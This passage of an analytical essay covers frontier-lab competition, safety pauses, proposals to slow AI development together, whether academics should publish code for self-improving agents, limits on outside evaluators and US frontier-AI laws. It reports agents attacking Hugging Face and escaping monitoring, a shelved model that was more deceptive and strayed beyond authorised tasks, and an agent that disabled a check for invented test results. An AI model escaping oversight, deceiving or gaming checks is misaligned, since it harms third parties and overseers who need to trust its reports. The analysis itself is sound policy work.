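OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, 11 days after R1 came out, but R1 can't have shortened the model's outside safety testing. On 17 January, Altman had already thanked the researchers who did that testing and said that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks. R1 may have influenced other things about the launch, such as OpenAI's decision to let free users try the model.

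OpenAI's "deep research" agent is a more suspicious case. OpenAI released it to its highest-paying customers on 2 February but didn't publish the safety report until 25 February, before a wider release. OpenAI said it had done the safety tests before the first launch. If so, only the publication was late. There is no evidence that R1 caused the delay.

The reports of shortened testing and OpenAI's competitor clause both followed in April. The clause seems to fit R1, since DeepSeek was a rival with fewer safeguards and could not recall the model. In the framework, OpenAI mentions the growing number of frontier developers and the continual spread of advanced AI, but doesn't name DeepSeek. It also says that even its best models, without any safeguards, couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. R1, which was on a par with o1, could therefore hardly have met the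 clause's condition for relaxing safeguards.

Anthropic had a similar reason to cut safety work, but four months after R1 it introduced stricter protections against theft and biological misuse for its most capable model. This counts against the idea that a shrinking lead makes every company less careful. It doesn't show that R1 made Anthropic more careful, because the protections were part of a policy from before R1.

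Altman's statement is therefore fairly good evidence that R1 affected release dates, but R1's effect on safety work is unproven. A shorter lead could have contributed to the shorter tests that the Financial Times described. Showing this would require comparing OpenAI's testing schedule from before 20 January with the one it followed.

R1 also combined a method, a model and a cheap product, so we can't tell from it what a method does by itself. DeepSeek's earlier work gives a hint, though. Almost a year before R1, the company had published R1's learning algorithm in a paper on mathematical reasoning. Specialists took an interest then, but only after DeepSeek had a model that could take customers away did the stock market fall and Altman announce that releases would come sooner.

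### The pause at OpenAI

OpenAI instead tightened its safeguards in the summer of 2026, when competition was at least as intense. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped its most advanced models from working in research clusters if they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored each part of the work as that part met new security requirements. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

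OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this gap in precautions to OpenAI underestimating what the model could do. His explanation did not involve a rival or a paper.

Astra's hacking ability separately led OpenAI to tighten its safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the model. Under the framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security rules. The written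 policy affected what OpenAI did, but the company still moved quickly, releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after the announcement.

OpenAI also cited rapid progress in its internal research as a reason for urgency. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to Fortune. So self-improvement inside OpenAI influenced its safeguards by making the company more cautious.

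In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

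OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is some evidence that it doesn't always put speed before safety. But it may also have had a commercial reason, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. The pause in August is better evidence that OpenAI will accept delays for safety, because hardly any customer would have noticed if it had kept training without better isolation.

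### Calls to slow down together

OpenAI says that its pause hurt it competitively and that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) attributes both points to *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit.

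Employees of frontier companies had made a similar argument in July, in their statement on pacing AI development. More than a thousand people asked for limits on their own industry, which is unusual, and many of them see the competition firsthand.

Dario Amodei wrote in September that two things had convinced him to slow down: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, if more capable, might take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

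1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this would need help from governments, presumably because competitors who agree to slow down could break competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

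Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI might go wrong. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In November he followed this with principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still opposes a complete pause. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but thinks his "Race to the Top" is a powerful way to counter it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. If this works as well as he says, norms spread among companies partly through recruitment, but he gives no figures.

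Outsiders doubt the sincerity of these appeals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that bound everyone could help it keep its lead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, on OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits. It also quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that America can't pause because China won't.

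The appeals are good evidence that people in the companies feel competitive pressure, or at least find it useful to say so. In these statements, they complain about other companies, other countries and missing regulation, but none of them asks universities to publish less.

Even companies that want common limits have trouble measuring them. Pachocki has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is when it predicts text, together with other measurements. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total uncertainty of 1,200 units. If one splits the page into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,500, their average uncertainties per piece are 1.2 and 0.8, and the second wrongly looks better. Measuring uncertainty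 per word or per character would avoid this problem.

A bigger problem for self-improving methods is that perplexity depends only on the model, so an agent that rewrites its scaffold could become much more capable while its perplexity stays the same. Companies would need the other measurements to detect the improvement.

### Does competition reward safety?

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that competition has done more good than people expect. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), he writes that the pressure to release new models gave companies a strong incentive to build better tools for alignment, or making AI behave as intended.

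Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, says automated audits gave researchers a measure they could try to improve step by step. His main example is Petri, in which one AI model puts the model under test through long, realistic conversations and tries to get it to deceive, flatter, commit sabotage or help with misuse. Another model scores the results. Over 2025, the scores for Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models improved substantially.

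Rinehart's exception for xAI weakens his argument, because xAI faced the same competition, so competition can't be enough to produce better alignment. The companies that improved may have had more researchers working on it, or managers who cared more. A company might also improve the score more than it improves the model, especially if the model can detect when it is being tested. Rinehart warns that the trend may not continue as models become more capable, and OpenAI had to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra less than six months after he wrote.

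He doesn't explain the incentive in terms of customers, but they are the most obvious source of one. People who pay for an agent want it to do what they asked and to tell the truth about what it did. That gives companies a reason to fix some failures and much less reason to fix others:

| Failure | Who suffers | Would customers notice? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent invents test results | The customer | Usually, sooner or later |
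| A model refuses a harmless request | The customer | Immediately, and they may want fewer safeguards |
| A model flatters its user | The user | Often not, and some enjoy it |
| A model helps someone plan an attack | Strangers | Only if it becomes news |
| Agents break into another company during training | That company | Only if it becomes news |
| Agents weaken safety monitoring inside a lab | Possibly everyone | Almost never |

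Customers can reward the wrong thing, such as flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model far too agreeable. The update had done well in trials with users, and OpenAI had released it even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. Users complained once the flattery was bad enough, but a milder version might have sold very well.

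Customers sometimes reward a company for protecting other people. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. But the military, also a customer, cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks.

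Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack fits this well, because an incident that did little economic damage led to much stronger safeguards. Amodei would object that the same mistake by more capable agents could do too much damage to recover from.

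Customers have the least influence over self-improvement inside a frontier lab, because the agents there research models that outsiders can't buy yet. If the agents cut corners on safety but the resulting product works well, customers have no reason to complain. The company may still care, as OpenAI did when it lost weeks of training to the attack, but it has to find the problem itself or wait for a victim to report it.

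## Would publishing less, or differently, reduce the pressure?

If every university stopped publishing methods for self-improving AI, the frontier labs would keep using the methods they already use internally. Outsiders would lose most of the systems they can examine in detail and would have to rely on the companies to tell them how self-improvement works and where it goes wrong.

Companies may disclose less over time. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They found seven through a search for relevant papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier labs, and nine were academics.

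By the count in the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The detailed results are less one-sided. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company, or that companies would sell a weaker version and use the full one themselves. The most common reasons were:

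| Why a company would keep the model | Interviews | Why it would release the model | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing it would speed up competitors | 12 | The company needs revenue and investors | 10 |
| Scarce chips are worth more doing research | 10 | Governments would step in | 7 |
| Others could copy or misuse it | 6 | The company's business model or culture favours openness | 6 |

The 12 interviews about competitive advantage offer some support for one link in the claim, since people close to the labs think shared capabilities help rivals catch up. But the interviewees were talking about a frontier model that can do research, which is worth far more to a rival than a scaffold is. None of the 14 core questions was about academic papers.

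In the interviews, staff at frontier companies said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged it. Academics were more sceptical, and one PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". This is a problem for anyone who wants universities to hold back their work. Researchers who doubt that a method could lead to danger have little reason to keep its code private, and many of those who take the danger seriously work at companies that already publish little.

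According to the abstract, almost all the participants favoured measures to increase transparency. In the body of the paper, only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed "red lines", often without being asked about it. They wanted companies to report how far they had automated their research and to reveal more about internal deployment. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) similarly recommends public hearings with company executives under oath.

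Only 14 per cent of the people invited took part, and those with strong views were probably more likely to accept. Field coded the interviews alone and used Claude to sort the answers that the charts are based on. The interviews are useful as a record of the reasons people gave, but they can't show how common each view is among AI researchers.

### Arguments for openness

Strangers can find faults in published code, as one team did when it tested the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive under changing permission rules. Critics of openness could reply that Zhang and colleagues might have given that team a private copy, but the team would have had to know the code was worth requesting, and researchers aren't always eager to help people look for mistakes in their work.

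Publication also helps safety researchers learn from each other's failures. Anyone designing a monitor for self-improving agents can study the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled the check for invented test results. Researchers could publish such failures without the method that produced them, which would help competitors less. However, readers can't tell whether a failure would happen elsewhere unless they know what the agent could see and change.

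Openness may also keep power from becoming too concentrated. Six of the 25 interviewees worried that the first company or country to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead. A free scaffold does little to prevent this, since a group still can't compete at the frontier without chips or a strong model. More competitors near the front can also make a race more dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But that model counts only the risk of an accident, not what a single winner might do with an AI that works as intended, so people who fear the winner more than an accident will accept a closer race.

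### Arguments for restraint

The main argument for publishing less is that followers catch up sooner when they can read about a method. Withholding it helps only until somebody else publishes something similar. If ten groups each have a 20 per cent chance of publishing the same idea, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will. Bostrom and two colleagues called a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016, because the group least worried about the danger decides for everyone. With roughly 500 papers on self-improving AI published in a quarter, one cautious group can probably delay a method by a few months at most. That delay could still matter for a large breakthrough, but matters very little for a tool that replaces text in a file.

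People can also reuse code without its safeguards. Someone able to remove a container could probably write a simple self-improvement loop from scratch, so releasing the code adds little to what that person can do. The greater concern is a user who never sets up proper isolation because the instructions don't require it. Better instructions and defaults would help that user more than secrecy.

Nobody can recall code once others have copied it. An old scaffold can also become more capable when somebody connects it to a newer model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's did with the next version of Claude. A group that tests its agent with this year's model and finds it harmless has not shown that it will be harmless with next year's. This seems to me the best reason for caution. Supporters of openness can point out that scaffolds become outdated quickly and that the owners of commercial models can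 refuse service, but the concern applies most to scaffolds that work with models anyone can download.

### Why researchers publish, and what they could work on instead

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, give the traditional scientific reason for publishing, that others can then check the results and build on them. They regret that some industrial labs are moving away from open research, and warn companies not to use fears of misuse as an excuse to protect their competitive position. They accept "managed openness", meaning some limits where a publication could harm society, but don't say where those limits should be.

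Researchers also have personal reasons to publish, since a good paper leads to jobs and funding. These reasons can change when they start a company. Jeff Clune helped publish the Darwin Gödel Machine with all its code, but Schlak reports that the founders of Clune's start-up are guarded about how they are proceeding. Commercial pressure may therefore lead researchers to publish less, even if no one asks them to for safety reasons.

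Weston and Foerster would rather change what researchers work on. Both work at Meta and have helped build self-improving AI systems. Weston worked on language models that reward themselves, and Foerster worked on The AI Scientist. They now argue that the goal should be "co-improvement", in which people and AI do research together and each gets better at it. They want researchers to build tests of how well an AI helps people choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors, and to train models to do better on those tests, as companies already do for coding.

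They expect this to be both safer and faster than autonomous self-improvement. People can steer the work at each step, and for now people and AI are good at different things. Past breakthroughs needed both new data and new methods, which researchers found only after many failed attempts. An AI partner that shortened this search would speed up research.

This position paper reports no experiments, and its two promises are hard to reconcile. If co-improvement is faster, publishing a method for it would help followers catch up, just as publishing a self-improving method would. If people later slow the work down, competitors will have a reason to leave them out. A Chinese professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Weston and Foerster also expect the process to end in a system that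 can improve itself. Their proposal would do more for norms, because a field that rewarded good collaboration would train students to expect a person to take part in each round.

### What companies let evaluators publish

A company that is considering slowing down needs to know how careful its rivals are, and it can't learn that from a university paper. Outside evaluators could tell it, but Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Yet Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence" a few days later.

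The companies feared that evaluators who worked inside one lab could carry its secrets to another. Measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two labs at once. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it keeps the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details but doesn't want to approve whole reports.

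The fear of leaks is reasonable. To show that agents have sped up a company's research, an evaluator may have to describe how the agents did it, which rivals would like to know. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as a reason for letting METR see almost everything an employee can see and then publish its conclusions, instead of making all the evidence public.

But a report is less convincing if the company being evaluated has control over it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is careful. An independent evaluator would find a serious problem at a careless company 80 per cent of the time, and never at a careful one. A clean report then raises the company's estimate to 83 per cent. If a careless rival could secretly get half of all bad findings removed, a clean report would raise the estimate to only 63 per cent. A company that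 would slow down if it were 75 per cent sure of its rival would do so only in the first case. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of companies deciding when to stop, if companies have too little of this kind of trust, both race until disaster.

A right of veto reduces trust even if the company never uses it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. A rival can see that this review was published intact, but it can't know whether Anthropic blocked another one.

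METR had better terms for its November assessment of Anthropic's pace, because it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. In the example above, letting evaluators announce every cut would bring a clean, uncut report back to 83 per cent. A report with cuts would still be hard to interpret, because the company might have removed evidence of a problem or only a trade secret.

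Evaluators also censor themselves a little. METR writes that its need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it contested in its pilot assessment of four companies, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between them. METR stands by its conclusions, but a company deciding whether to slow down needs such comparisons to know whether the others are as careful as it is. Company funding could add to the problem. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

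Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, so a verdict without its evidence isn't worth much. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months.

Legislators have run into the same conflict. A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's November report. The company refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that its redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning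 reinforced concerns that companies put competition before public safety.

A confidential copy would protect Anthropic's lead and let somebody outside the industry check METR's work. It would reassure a rival only if the committee then published its conclusions. Still, this suggests a sensible approach, in which companies would keep techniques that speed up research private and publish as much as possible about safeguards and failures.

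### Ways to publish differently

University groups have more choices than publishing everything or nothing. The options differ in whether they would protect the leader's lead or raise the standard of care:

| Option | Effect on the lead | Effect on norms |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Delays followers for as long as they need to rebuild the method | Marks the method as one that needs caution |
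| Results without code | Slows small companies more than frontier labs | Unclear |
| Code with isolation built in | None | Makes care the default |
| Stricter conference review | Almost none | Probably the largest effect |
| Access for vetted researchers | Delays followers until somebody leaks the code | Marks the method as one that needs caution |

The best-known staged release was that of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but released only a version less than a tenth of its full size, because it feared that people would mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little to slow others. In August two recent Brown University graduates released their own replica of the full model, and Nvidia announced a language model more than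 five times as large. The staged release had more effect on norms, since it started a long argument about whether AI researchers should publish everything they build.

A scaffold doesn't come in different sizes, so a university would have to stage its release differently, perhaps by publishing the paper first and the code six months later. This would delay a company only by the time it needs to write its own version, and the open copy of AlphaEvolve took only weeks. Clark describes an idea from the start-up Thinking Machines to offer a new model first as an online service, then let customers adapt it, and release the weights last. A university could also run its agent as a service, but few groups could afford searches as expensive as the Darwin Gödel Machine's for outside users.

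Publishing the results without the code has more serious drawbacks. A frontier lab can rebuild the method from a good description, so the group would mainly inconvenience small companies and the researchers who might find faults. Leaving out the description as well would better protect the group's lead. But every company would still learn from the scores that the method works, and in Conitzer's model that news can be enough to make a company start recursive self-improvement. The scores are the part of the publication most likely to alarm competitors, and without the description or code, nobody outside the group could check whether the alarm is justified.

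Building the isolation into the code seems clearly worth doing. The program could run only inside a container, block every connection except the one to the model's provider, and pause after a few rounds until a person has read the changes. Users could remove these limits, but many would leave them in place. The researchers have usually done most of the work already, so they could release the configuration they used with almost no extra work. For Hyperagents, this would probably give users the memory and network limits that the public code seems to lack. Built-in isolation would not slow a follower, however.

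Conferences could make this a condition of acceptance. The NeurIPS checklist has no item on programs that rewrite themselves, so the organisers could add one to ask whether the system runs code no person has read, how the researchers isolated it, and whether the public version has the same protection. Students need accepted papers to build a career, so conferences can influence what students consider normal. The ICLR conference, where Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, also held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026, and a workshop could try such a rule before a whole conference adopts it. However, conference review can't do much about the lead, because researchers usually put their papers online before review is finished, and it doesn't cover company blog posts.

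Finally, a group could share code only with researchers who apply and agree to conditions. Outsiders could still look for faults, and competitors would have to wait. But it would be hard to keep the number of people with access small enough to make a leak unlikely. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the code, the chance of a leak is 26 per cent with 30 people and 87 per cent with 200. Someone would also have to choose among the applicants, and an unknown student with a good idea would probably do worse than a well-connected professor. These restrictions might make sense for a method that let an agent retrain a strong model without help, but they are out of proportion for the scaffolds universities have released so far.

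### Whom the law covers

US state laws on frontier AI impose duties on companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

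SB 53's limit on computing power excludes universities in practice, though its revenue limit alone wouldn't exclude them all, since a large university can take in more than $500 million a year. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 400 trillion operations a second during training, the eight chips that ran the Mendel Gödel Machine's main experiment would need about 1,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Most of the scaffold groups trained no model. The law mentions universities mainly as beneficiaries. It sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California.

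New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 description by the news site The Paypers. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also exempted accredited colleges and universities doing academic research. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, adds yearly independent audits from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the audits apply to large frontier developers, so they would not cover a university group that trains no frontier model.

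These laws therefore do nothing to make academic releases more careful, but they could make the releases matter less. A company that has to meet a legal minimum can't fall below it just because academic practice has become lax. This protection is limited for now, since companies in California write the frameworks they must follow. The laws also leave out a start-up that connects a downloaded scaffold to somebody else's model. It trains nothing, so it escapes these duties just as a university does, even though it may be running the agent on customers' systems.

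Proposed federal bans could reach further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. A ban based on what a system can do, rather than who built it, could apply to universities as well as companies. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

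The effect of such a ban on universities would depend on how it defined RSI. A ban on any AI that helps to modify itself and continues from the new version would outlaw the Darwin Gödel Machine and a good deal of ordinary research. A narrower ban, on AI that designs and trains its own successor without human help, would not cover any of the published scaffolds. Congress could also apply the ban only above a set amount of computing power, which would exempt universities but might miss a company that greatly improved its agents without training a new model.

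Banning a paper about an experiment also raises free-speech questions that banning the experiment itself might not. In *Junger v. Daley*, a 2000 case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the US Constitution's free-speech protection covers source code. That protection has limits, but a law against publishing self-improvement code would probably face a serious challenge in court. A US law would also miss some of the main publishers, who work outside the country. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper came from Vancouver, Toronto and Tokyo, and American companies could still have read it.
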